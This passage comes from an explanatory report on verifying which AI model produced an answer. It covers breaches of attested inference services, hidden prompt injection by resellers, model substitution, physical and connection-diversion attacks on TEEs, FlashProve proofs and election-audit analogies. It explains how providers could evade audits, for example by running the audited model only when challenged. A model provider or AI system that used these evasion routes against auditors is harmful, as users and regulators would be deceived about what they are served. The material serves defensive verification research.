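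The manifest lists what the agency has approved, which an auditor may not have tested. Bicakci wants separate audits and checks for bias, since a TEE will run a biased model as reliably as a fair one. An applicant could tell that an audit covered the approved model only if the audit report gave the same hash as the manifest. An agency that maintains its own manifest also has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer a regulator or another independent body to maintain it.

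Nobody has yet tested the system on real applications. Bicakci presents a design without a prototype, and says that an agency would have to measure the delays and costs itself. Even a working version would not verify the panel's decision, which matters most to applicants. The bundle shows only the model's output to the panel, and the panel can disagree with the model's scores and records its own decision separately.

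## What went wrong at services that offered attestation

In November 2026, Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell access to AI models running in trusted execution environments (TEEs), reported that intruders had got into their systems. Later that month, a researcher known as KTibow published a weakness in the encryption of a third service, Venice.

Customers use these services for privacy. In principle, only the software inside the TEE can read their requests, and they can check that software through attestation. The failures exposed private data or could have done so. Neither NEAR AI nor Miller, who examined all three services, reports that anyone got answers from the wrong model. However, some of these faults could have let someone change a model or its instructions, and the attestation might have looked no different.

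### Phala: protection not switched on

Phala runs models only in TEEs. It used attestation as evidence for its promise of zero data retention, which means not storing requests and answers after processing them.

The cybersecurity company Dragos discovered breaches at several AI providers by sending AI services about two million prompts between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained its own web link and fake login details. If anyone used the details, Dragos knew someone had read that prompt. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), intruders had been copying requests at three providers, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Some of the copied requests carried the zero-retention setting.

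On 22 November the gateway OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name them. It links to security notices from several companies, including Phala, but some of those companies may have stayed on the platform. OpenRouter had still not named the three by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller lists Phala as one of the three, based on a post on X. The traffic figures are consistent with this. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's business, and sent none after 11 November.

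Miller reports that the breached Phala server was running in a developer bypass mode, which skips the normal protection. The intruder also needed access to Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. The service was not using the hardware as promised, so the theft was not a hardware failure. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems at Phala, where customers' traffic went through software left in bypass mode.

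Miller does not say what the server's attestation showed at the time. If the chip's measurement covered the bypass setting, a careful customer could have seen it and refused to send anything; otherwise, the attestation would have looked normal. Customers who reached Phala through OpenRouter were in a weaker position either way, because their requests went through a gateway before reaching the server. Dragos warns that every company along such a route can see the entire prompt and response.

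Attested services carry at most 0.5% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, so Miller considers them overrepresented among the three removed providers. One case is too few to show that attested services are less safe than ordinary ones, but it shows that the word "attested" in a provider's description is not enough to establish that a service is safe.

In June 2026, a fault in the systems around Phala's TEEs let an attacker alter a start-up script on other customers' virtual machines and copy their secrets. Phala stated that the TEEs and the attestation chain were not affected. The attacker was after data, but this case bears more directly on model identity because someone other than the customer changed what the customer's machine ran.

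### NEAR AI: a flaw in the attested software

NEAR AI's TEE was working, but an intruder exploited a flaw in the software inside it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, explains that the flaw was in SGLang, a free program for serving models, and let the intruder run code on one of the company's servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

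Most of the losses that NEAR AI confirmed were in systems around the model servers:

- The intruder downloaded names, email addresses and some billing details of about 100 users of a discontinued chat product.
- The intruder also got into 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use TEEs, and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs.
- Logs exposed the access keys of two business customers.

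NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had read stored conversations from the chat product. It fixed the vulnerability on all its servers, replaced its credentials, told the affected users and reported the vulnerability to SGLang's developers. It also acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the TEE.

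Orca Security had found several flaws in SGLang and reported them through CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Two of them let outsiders run code on servers that exposed certain features to the network. These findings do not establish that the NEAR AI intruder used any of the flaws.

The attestation was probably correct throughout. NEAR AI publishes its code and settings so anyone can verify what is running, and the server was running that code, including the flaw. An intruder who gets in after start-up does not change the chip's measurement. A customer who checked the attestation on 8 November would presumably have got the expected result and then sent a request that the intruder could read.

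According to Miller, the vulnerable part of SGLang was a function for loading new weights into a running server, a detail that matters more for audits than for privacy. Nobody has reported that the intruder changed a model. But because the function can replace the weights after they are first loaded, a hash taken at that point is not enough to show which model is running now. The provider could also use the function for an ordinary update and leave customers with an attestation that no longer matches the model.

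### Venice: encryption with a gap

Venice is a reseller that passes its customers' encrypted prompts through its servers to a TEE that another company runs, and the encrypted answers come back the same way. KTibow found that the encryption did not cover the information that determines who can decrypt the answers. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could have changed that information and read the answers. KTibow did not claim that anyone had exploited this weakness.

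According to KTibow, Venice or Phala could also have inserted an instruction into a customer's conversation. This could break confidentiality, and it would also change the system the customer was served. An attestation that covers only the software and weights would be the same with or without the added instruction.

Dragos found changes of this kind at services without attestation. One seller on a marketplace for AI models was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A routing service similar to OpenRouter was forwarding some requests to that marketplace without telling its customers. The service has since told Dragos that it stopped. The Hacker News does not report which models answered the forwarded requests. At a minimum, these customers had lost control over who ran their model and what instructions it received, which did not happen in the thefts at other providers.

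### What the volunteer reviewers found and missed

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice all rely on dstack, an open-source program for running applications in TEEs. The company zkSecurity audited dstack in 2025. Miller knows of no other professional audit of these services' software and no bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) covering it. Volunteers have done most of the checking by reading the public code, collecting the attestations and looking for anything the operator could change without the attestation revealing it.

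teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, was the most thorough of these reviewers. It published a review of every software image NEAR AI had released since July, dozens in all. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions had no password. In September it added that only one program, written by NEAR AI, stood between those functions and outside requests. By its own account, teemoon did not notice that one of the functions could run an intruder's code, or that NEAR AI's program had a flaw that let an outside request through. The intruder used both in November, when the password was still missing.

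Since March, four volunteer reviews had examined the Venice code that contained KTibow's weakness, and all four missed it. Miller wrote one and Juraj Bednar wrote two. Bednar had built his own program for encrypting requests to Venice, so he had a practical reason to understand the design. Four reviews are much weaker evidence than four independent checks if every reviewer looks for the same kinds of fault.

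Without the public code, teemoon could not have given the warning, KTibow could not have made the discovery, and customers would still be relying on Venice's description of its encryption. But publishing evidence does not ensure that a qualified person reads all of it, or that the company acts on what that person finds. An ordinary customer could not have learned from teemoon's reviews how much a missing password would matter, because teemoon had not seen it either.

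Paid experts with access to a company's staff can examine its systems more closely. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in Meta's Private Processing. In one, the system loaded configuration files after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those files to run other code while users' phones continued to accept the server. Unlike the theft at Phala, this could have directly undermined the claim that the attested software was the software in use. Trail of Bits also describes the fixes.

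The WhatsApp auditors had a contract and a defined system to examine, while teemoon was following a service that kept releasing new versions, so it would be unfair to call the volunteers careless.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

No one has reported that the hardware failed in the cases above, but researchers have shown that it can fail if the attacker has physical access to the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) covers three physical attacks from autumn 2025, called Battering RAM, Wiretap and TEE.fail. The first two worked only on processors with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with the current type and defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The attacker needs cheap equipment, a few minutes with the server and control of the operating system.

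The company that operates the server normally has all of these, though a burglar rarely would. Schneier does not accept the need for physical access as a defence, because TEEs are supposed to protect against people who have it.

Phala (2025) responded on the day TEE.fail was published, telling customers that they remained fully protected and did not need to do anything. It also acknowledged that an attacker could use the TEE.fail method to work out cryptographic keys, and that attestation alone does not prove where a program is running. Stolen encryption keys could expose customers' requests, and a dishonest provider with stolen attestation-signing keys could issue a report for the audited model while running a cheaper one.

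Users would therefore benefit from knowing who physically controls a server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a scheme called Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses vouch that a TEE belongs to a particular cloud operator even if the operator doesn't prove it. The operators' own evidence is limited. Google Cloud's attestation turned out to include no real endorsement from Google for TEEs based on Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. Outsiders also cannot rebuild Google's firmware for these machines, because Google compiles its own version with proprietary tools.

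A secret physical attack is less likely when the server is known to be in a reputable data centre, but the customer then has to trust the data centre's staff, and attestation was supposed to reduce the need for such trust. Knowing the server's location also does little for users when the AI provider owns the data centre, as Google did in its double-blind pilot.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a September 2026 attack that also requires control of the server and added hardware. It makes the processor accept out-of-date encrypted data as current. Reading secret data mainly threatens privacy, but false data could also change what a protected program computes, so this type of attack may matter to someone who wants to know how an answer was produced.

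### Connections to another machine

An attestation can be genuine and still come from a different machine than the one that answers the user. Many services use attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can divert such a connection so that the user's device verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one.

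Designers try to prevent this by cryptographically tying the attestation to the connection. The researchers tested seven ways of doing so, and none stopped the diversion. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. It affects Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, the system that Trail of Bits had audited.

If an attacker diverted the pharmacy customer's connection, the attacker could read the customer's question about a dose and answer it with any model, even though the attestation correctly described the audited model on the other machine. SC Media mentions no case of anyone using this fault against real users.

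The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on attested connections called SEAT. The group is incorporating formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a protocol has the properties its designers claim. That should catch errors before companies build the protocol into products, but users will still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those who question whether confidential computing can give European organisations real control over data they keep on other companies' machines.

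### TRACE

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took over an AI attestation standard called TRACE. The standard provides verifiable evidence about AI agents while they are in use. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, names its developers as AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the research institute TII and the confidential computing company OPAQUE.

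A common format could help customers who deal with several providers, since each provider now presents its evidence in its own way. Evidence from a running system could also reveal changes that a measurement at start-up misses. For each of the failures above, however, the record would need to contain something specific:

| Failure | Could it also change the model or its answers? | What runtime evidence would need to record |
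|---|---|---|
| Phala's bypass mode | Possibly, since the normal protection was off | Whether the protection was on when the request arrived |
| Flaw in NEAR AI's attested software | Yes, the intruder could run code on the server | Code and weights loaded after the start, in a record the intruder could not alter |
| Gap in Venice's encryption | Yes, if someone added an instruction | The full prompt the model received, and the key used to encrypt the answer |
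| Physical attack | Yes, if the attacker got the signing keys | Independent proof of who holds the machine |
| Diverted connection | Yes, another machine could answer | Which machine produced this particular answer |

Phala's bypass mode is probably the easiest of these to make visible, because it is a setting with a right and a wrong value. A vulnerability that nobody has discovered is much harder. Before the intrusion, even a perfect record of NEAR AI's server would have shown approved software working normally. Physical attacks are also difficult, because someone who has stolen a chip's signing key can forge evidence that depends on its signature.

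OPAQUE has also proposed a standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that allows a model's weights to run only on approved hardware. It mainly protects the developer against theft, but it requires a reliable link between particular weights and a particular machine, which an auditor would also need. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

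## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an answer

Users of an attested server must trust the chip's maker and everyone with physical access to the machine. A zero-knowledge proof can show which weights produced an answer without requiring that trust. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, then sends an answer with a proof, a file that nobody could feasibly make unless those weights give that answer to that input. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

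In 2024, researchers demonstrated these proofs on small models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that handles a model with 400 billion weights. Making a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

### What the proof establishes

The provider acts as the prover, and a user, auditor or regulator runs a program called the verifier. The prover proves that the weights behind a given commitment produce a given output from a given input. The verifier has the commitment, the input and the output, but only the prover has the weights.

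A proof system of this kind needs three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a dishonest prover has practically no chance of getting the verifier to accept it.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer itself reveals.

FlashProve and many similar systems use a type of proof called a zkSNARK. The "zk" stands for zero knowledge. The "S" stands for succinct, which means the proof is small and takes much less work to check than the original computation. The "N" stands for non-interactive, because the proof is a single file and the prover and verifier don't have to exchange messages.

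A small example shows how checking a computation can be easier than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying table A by table B gives table C:

| Table | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and applies them to the rows of B, which gives 5×1 + 6×10 = 65 and 7×1 + 8×10 = 87. Applying 65 and 87 to the rows of A gives 239 and 543. The checker then applies 1 and 10 to the rows of C and also gets 239 and 543, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553.

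For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes less than a thousandth of the arithmetic of the full multiplication. A wrong table passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, which is extremely unlikely if the checker draws them from a large enough range.

The checker in this example needs to see the tables, but a provider wants to keep its weights secret. FlashProve therefore uses a more elaborate technique called the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about one value at a random point. The provider then has to prove only a few values that depend on the committed weights. One run of the model involves about 2,000 of these checks, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026).

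The prover must fix its figures before it receives the random numbers, just as a voting machine in a Benaloh challenge must fix the encrypted ballot before the voter says whether to test it. In a non-interactive proof, no one supplies the numbers, so the software derives them from a hash of everything the prover has fixed so far. If the prover later changes a figure, the random numbers change too.

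### From a proved test score to a proved answer

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to connect a published test result with the model in use. They consider a provider that wants to advertise a score but keep its weights private. Their method has four steps:

1. Software converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic operations. It also produces a proving key for the provider and a verification key for everybody else.
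2. The provider runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way.
3. The provider makes a proof for each question and answer. Every proof includes the same hash of the weights.
4. The provider bundles the proofs into an attestation of the score, which anyone can check.

The simplest bundle contains all the model's answers, so outsiders can calculate more than the advertised score. For example, they could check whether a face recognition model with good overall accuracy does worse for some groups of people. But a competitor could also train a copy of the model on those answers. To prevent this, the provider can add a proof that reveals only the final score. Outsiders then can't look for other problems, and someone has to check the code that calculates the score.

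A user or auditor who has received an answer can later challenge the provider to prove that it came from weights with the same hash. South and colleagues call this approach "predict, then prove" because the user gets the answer immediately and the proof follows seconds or minutes later, or only if somebody asks for it. They think it would suit areas such as medicine, where a regulator has approved a particular model and may need to investigate a decision long afterwards.

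Each challenge covers only one answer. If users pick answers at random, the chance of catching a dishonest provider grows with the number of challenges, as it does when a verifier recomputes a sample. Unlike recomputation, this method doesn't require the person checking to have the weights or rely on an intermediary who does.

A successful challenge shows that the audited weights give this answer to this input, but not that the provider used them at the time. Suppose an employer's screening service secretly uses a cheaper model that agrees with the audited one on 95% of applicants. It could run the audited model only when challenged and still pass 95% of the time. It would take 59 random challenges to have a 95% chance of catching the service. An applicant whose own result passes still learns that the audited model would have made the same decision. Long text is harder to fake this way because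 two models rarely write the same paragraph.

The models in these experiments were small even for 2024. They included a model that recognises handwritten digits, one that generates faces, and nanoGPT, a small language model designed to replicate GPT-2. The proofs for the digit model's entire test set totalled less than 100 megabytes. The language model needed a separate proof for every token, so long answers took a lot of computation to prove, although several computers could work on the proofs at once.

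Proving the output of larger models was still very slow a year later. A 2025 preprint, cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, reported 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core. At that speed, proving a 200-token answer would take more than eight hours. The preprint did not describe its experimental setup, so these figures are only a rough guide.

### How FlashProve works

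Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They had in mind a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with answers on their way to the user. 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, gives a detailed account of the technical report. The process has four stages:

1. **Commit.** The provider encodes the weights and computes a commitment to them. For the test model this took about 39 minutes. Each user downloads about 6.5 megabytes once.
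2. **Answer.** The provider answers requests as usual and keeps a complete record of them.
3. **Prove.** Separate hardware later repeats the computation and records the steps, including the matrix multiplications and the rounding. It then makes a proof that these steps used the committed weights and followed the rules.
4. **Check.** The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

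According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one commitment is enough for roughly 16 million requests.

The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose special leaderboard version had caused the dispute in 2025. In Maverick's mixture-of-experts layers, a router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one shared expert always runs. As a result, about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion weights are active for any one token.

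FlashProve has to prove only that the experts that ran did their computations correctly and that the router picked the right ones. It hides which experts ran, since that could reveal something about the weights, but it does not hide the model's architecture. The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, too much for a single GPU, so the software keeps them in main memory and loads them onto the GPU in portions. This lets it run on one 80-gigabyte GPU with about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

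Proving many requests together saves the most time. FlashProve has to show that the weights used for each request match the commitment, and requests in the same batch can share part of that work. A single request with 1,024 tokens took about 58 seconds on one H100 GPU. A batch of 24 took about 223 seconds, or nine seconds per request, which raised the speed from 17.6 to 110 tokens per second. The gain then levels off. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 123 tokens per second for a batch of 64, a size that the software's guide describes as unreliable on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory.

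An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had also proved computations by Maverick:

| | FlashProve | VerInf |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | One DGX Spark, a desktop computer |
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 58 seconds alone, 9 seconds in a batch of 24 | 14.3 hours |
| Size of the proof | 18.78 megabytes | 93.6 gigabytes |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores |

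杨 describes FlashProve as 5,500 times faster than conventional methods, which is roughly the ratio of 14.3 hours to nine seconds. Some of that gap is due to hardware, because an H100 is far more powerful than a DGX Spark. 孙 points out that the two tests also used different tasks. The smaller proofs and quicker checks probably matter more to users, few of whom would download 93.6 gigabytes to verify one answer.

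Checking a FlashProve proof requires no GPU. Pogorelec reports that checking one takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so an ordinary laptop might not be much slower than the 24-thread machine in the test.

### What the proofs cost

The researchers compared FlashProve with vLLM running Maverick on eight H100s. Per GPU, proving 24 requests took about 72 times as long as processing the same text with vLLM. At the heaviest load they tested, proving took about 94 times as long.

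vLLM was only reading the text in this comparison, which is much quicker than writing it. Compared with the full cost of a chat in which the model writes a long reply, the extra cost of a proof should be somewhat lower than these figures suggest.

Even so, proving every answer would take a lot of computing power and bandwidth. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove about 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens in a day. A service with a million such requests a day would need more than 100 GPUs just for the proofs, and its users would have to download almost 19 terabytes of them. By comparison, NVIDIA reported a slowdown of less than 5% for running a model inside protected hardware. Providers are therefore more likely to prove a random sample, or the answers that users challenge, as South and colleagues proposed.

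### How much of an answer one proof covers

In FlashProve's main test, each proof covered only one token of output. It showed that, given the prompt, the committed weights gave that token the highest score. The speed of 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens in the request, most of which the model read rather than wrote.

Checking one token gives only weak evidence about a whole answer. A cheaper model would often start its reply with the same token, and a provider could use the genuine model for that token and a different one for the rest. 孙 reports that the researchers also checked every token of the reply and found no measurable increase in the time needed. FlashProve checked about 39 reply tokens per second in that test. A user who wants to know where an answer came from should insist that every token be checked.

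Both versions assume greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, but most chat services draw tokens at random. To prove that it drew tokens honestly, the provider would have to fix the sampling settings and the random seed as well as the weights, and the proof would have to cover the draw. Token-DiFR already checks random draws, but its verifier needs the weights.

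### Trust in the proof software

Users can check a proof without trusting the provider's hardware, but they need a verifier program that works. A faulty verifier could accept a false proof, much as the hash checker from Election Systems & Software reported success when it had nothing to compare.

Cryptographic software is hard to review by hand, and the AI model Claude did a large share of the work, so the developers wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. According to 杨, about 95% of the published files are Lean proofs, and human experts wrote the six top-level statements defining what the system must guarantee. If one of those statements is wrong, the computer will have checked a proof of the wrong guarantee.

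The software includes two verifiers. One is slow and written in Lean, and the developers have proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is written in C++ and is for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the research paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them.

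No part of the prover, the program that makes the proofs, has been formally verified. This matters less to users than to providers. A correct verifier will reject a false proof no matter what software made it, but an error in the prover could leak information about the weights or cause an honest provider's proofs to fail.

Soundness also depends on a hash function, BLAKE2, which has no known practical attack. The researchers aimed for 128-bit security, so forging a proof should take around 2^128 steps, far more than any computer could perform. FlashProve avoids the types of cryptography that a large quantum computer could break.

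### Obstacles to using it in a real service

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, including the prompt. The pharmacy assistant's instructions and the passages from its leaflets count toward that limit, and might exceed it before the customer types anything. Some current models can take in a thousand times as much text.

The test used a public copy of Maverick that somebody else had quantized to 4 bits, not the weights Meta released. The researchers converted this copy to calculate entirely with whole numbers, because proof systems need exact arithmetic. An auditor who tested the original weights would therefore have tested a different model from the one in the proof. Schnabl and colleagues had the same problem with their quantized copies. 孙 lists the difference between how the live server and the proving software calculate among FlashProve's limitations. If rounding on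 the server leads it to pick a different token from the proving software, an honest provider cannot prove its answer.

Proofs also arrive after the answers, so a customer who asks about a dose may have taken the medicine by the time the check fails. Delayed proofs can expose a dishonest provider and discourage others, but they can't stop a bad answer from reaching a user or stop an intruder from smuggling out information in the answers.

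Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". The code is a research prototype and works only if the provider cooperates. No provider has announced plans to attach these proofs to its public service. 孙 quotes a sceptical user who wondered who would pay for them.

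### Other proof systems

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) presents a system from the company Lagrange Labs that proves a language model's computation from end to end, including every token it generates. This is a stronger claim than FlashProve's main test supports, but similar to what FlashProve's every-token version covers.

Attestable, a company, announced a system in August 2026, along with $20 million in funding. noze reports that it can handle about 16,000 tokens of text, far more than FlashProve and enough for many real conversations. Here too, the matrix multiplications must use whole numbers. The company says the length limit and the whole-number requirement are temporary, and it calls its speed measurements, made on one H100, early results.

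Other researchers have made proving faster by accepting weaker soundness. In one type of protocol, the provider commits to a record of every step in the computation, and the verifier inspects a few entries along random paths from the output back to the input. Proving can then take milliseconds instead of minutes, and the proofs are only moderately larger. AFTUNE checks random blocks of a model in a similar way, but needs protected hardware.

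The security argument for these protocols, which need less computation than a full proof, assumes that two models that behave differently also have clearly different internal numbers. Researchers have found this in experiments with an image classifier and Llama 2 7B. The assumption offers less assurance against a copy with very small changes, and a single check may miss cheating that a full proof would rule out. The method works best when users make many requests and the provider has a lot to lose from being caught even once.

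| Approach | Cost to the provider | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, main test | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of reading the text | Every token after the first |
| FlashProve, every reply token | About the same | Random sampling, long conversations |
| Checking random paths | Milliseconds per proof | Steps that the verifier did not inspect |

### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof links an answer to a commitment but does not show that the commitment came from the audited weights. If an audit report identifies the weights by a SHA-256 hash beginning 7d3a, a user cannot compare that hash with a FlashProve commitment, because the two are different kinds of fingerprint. The auditor would have to confirm that the commitment came from the audited weights and then sign it. A transparency log would still be useful for making sure that the auditor and the customers have the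 same commitment.

Auditors may be able to confirm that they are testing the model the public gets without seeing its weights. Constantin mentions that independent evaluators could use FlashProve for this. An evaluator would request proofs for the answers to its test questions, and users would request proofs for the answers they receive. If both sets of proofs pass against the same commitment, the same weights produced both sets of answers. South and colleagues built their method on the same idea, but with the provider running the test.

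Weights are only one part of the system, however. The blogger Kind distinguishes four guarantees a customer might want: that the provider passes on the input unchanged, passes on the settings unchanged, uses the requested model, and returns its output unchanged. A customer who wrote the complete input can check the input, model and output together, because a proof for a different prompt or answer would fail.

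Checking the proof requires the whole input, including the pharmacy's hidden instructions. The pharmacy could do this, but its customer knows only the question and would have to trust the pharmacy about what the instructions were. If the provider adds hidden text of its own, even the pharmacy cannot complete the check without the provider's help.

Anthropic's abandoned plan to weaken Claude Fable 5 for some AI developers illustrates the difference between changing a model's computation and changing its prompt. Steering vectors or further training would have changed the computation, so Anthropic could not have given a valid proof for the original weights. But it could have given a valid proof with a modified prompt, and only someone who knew the intended prompt would have noticed.

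Regulators would face similar gaps. 孙 describes a proposal to require companies to use certain chips to answer requests and not to train more powerful models. A company could prove that it had answered many requests in a given month, but the proof would not rule out that it was also training a model on other chips.

A proof that a given model produced an answer does not show that the answer is correct or safe. Anthropic suggests that before releasing new software, a developer could prove that a particular model had used at least a million tokens looking for vulnerabilities in it and found none. That would be better evidence than a chat log, which cannot prove which model did the work. But a different model, or the same one with better instructions, might have found a flaw.

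## Which election methods carry over to AI and which do not

AI researchers use many of the same tools as election researchers, including commitments, public logs, zero-knowledge proofs and random samples, but nobody seems to have published a full comparison of verifiable voting with AI auditing. Balan and colleagues borrowed the term "end-to-end verifiable" for the whole process of building and running a model, and knew of no project that had achieved it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to a comparison, in a passage that treats the checks on India's voting machines as a sampling problem. This section therefore draws on both literatures to make its own comparison, and neither field has endorsed most of the parallels.

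### The public record

An election's bulletin board and an AI transparency log both work only if everybody sees the same list. The bulletin board also lets anyone recompute the election result, because it holds every encrypted ballot. A log of model hashes contains no record of what the model told anyone. A provider could add commitments to the model's answers, but unlike votes, conversations don't add up to a result that observers could recompute.

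An AI provider's record is also harder to check for completeness. American election observers can compare the number of ballots with the list of people who voted, but nobody outside an AI company knows how many requests it received. Users with signed receipts can look for their own entries, as voters look for their confirmation codes, but they cannot tell how many other entries are missing.

The biggest difference between voters and AI users is that voters know what the record should contain, because they made their choice before the machine recorded it. *Trustworthy Evidence-Based Elections*, by Benaloh, Rønne and Volkamer, reports on research into Swiss internet voting, where voters receive codes by post that let them check whether their own device changed their vote. One of the Swiss systems lost this protection if a single online component was compromised. The pharmacy's customer has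 no such codes. They asked about the dose because they didn't know it, and they could only check what the audited model would have said by running that model, which the provider usually keeps to itself.

The election approach fits official decisions better. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that even when an agency publishes its rule, people can still wonder whether it used that rule in their own case. The paper proposes that the agency commit to the rule in advance and later prove that it applied the rule, which can stay secret. It calls this procedural regularity and gives as one example the lottery through which the US State Department allocates some visas. Bicakci's scheme for grant applications does something similar with a language model in place of a fixed rule. In both cases the applicant can learn that the agency followed its announced procedure,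 but not whether the procedure was good.

### Committing before the challenge

In a Benaloh challenge, the voting device has to commit to an encrypted ballot before it learns whether the voter will open it. *IMMACULATE* uses a similar approach for AI. The auditor sends requests like any other customer, and the provider returns each answer with a commitment to the logits. The auditor reveals its identity and asks for a proof only after receiving the commitment, so a provider that ran a cheaper model can't change what it committed to once it learns of the audit. According to the paper's analysis of strategic cheating, a provider that only wants to save money does best to commit to the logits of the model it really ran, and those logits reveal the substitution.

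The challenge that South and colleagues propose has no such step, so a provider could run the audited model only when challenged and avoid detection.

Challenges work better for AI than for elections in one respect. Voters must discard any ballot they challenge, but customers can still rely on an answer they have challenged, because a zero-knowledge proof does not reveal the model's weights.

Keeping the auditor's identity secret is difficult with AI. A voting machine collects little information about the person using it, but an AI provider sees the account, the payment details and the wording of every question, any of which might give an auditor away. *VeriLLM* (2025) makes checks indistinguishable from user requests in a network where many independent computers run the model. The network also uses unpredictable random numbers to choose which parts of the computation to inspect, and does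 so only after all participants have posted their commitments. But a scheduler passes the requests along in that network, whereas a company that serves its customers directly has no such go-between to hide the auditor.

### Sampling with a stated risk

*MERGE* (2024), a design for in-person voting at remote locations, states that the risk limit of an election audit must hold however an attacker falsifies the electronic records, provided only that the attacker commits to them before anyone draws the sample.

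An auditor could give a similar guarantee for recorded AI answers. If a provider substitutes another model for 1% or more of its answers, an auditor who checks a random sample of 299 has at most about a 5% chance of missing the substitution. This assumes that the auditor can recognise a substituted answer, which is doubtful for quantized copies.

An AI auditor has to choose how much error the audit should detect, such as 1%, while in an election the margin determines how much error would change the winner. India's election audit uses a fixed sample that ignores the margin. Its voting machines print paper slips, and officials count the slips from five machines in each assembly segment, a local constituency. That comes to about 20,600 of the country's 1.05 million machines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calculates that if someone has tampered with 5% of the machines in a segment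 of 250 polling stations, a sample of five will miss all of them 77% of the time. If 20% are affected, the chance of missing them is still 33%. The paper recommends a risk-limiting audit instead.

An AI service has no margin of victory that auditors can use to set the sample size. Somebody has to decide instead how much substitution is tolerable, and the people affected may not agree. An election audit can ignore errors too small to change the winner, but every AI answer affects the person who receives it. If an employer's screening service uses the wrong model for one applicant in a thousand, a sample of 299 will miss this about 74% of the time, and even a correct pass does not help the applicants whom the wrong model rejected.

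An AI service also needs a new sample for each period and each version because it keeps running, whereas an election happens once and officials can resolve an inconclusive sample by counting every ballot. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that models may change more often than anyone audits them. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. A weekly identity test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of falsely flagging an honest provider at least once in a year. A risk-limiting audit avoids this problem because it never overturns a correct result.

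### Software independence

Rivest (2025), in *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence*, says there is no good way to tell whether a voting system is running the right software. Even a hostile country could supply the software, as long as officials audit the paper ballots.

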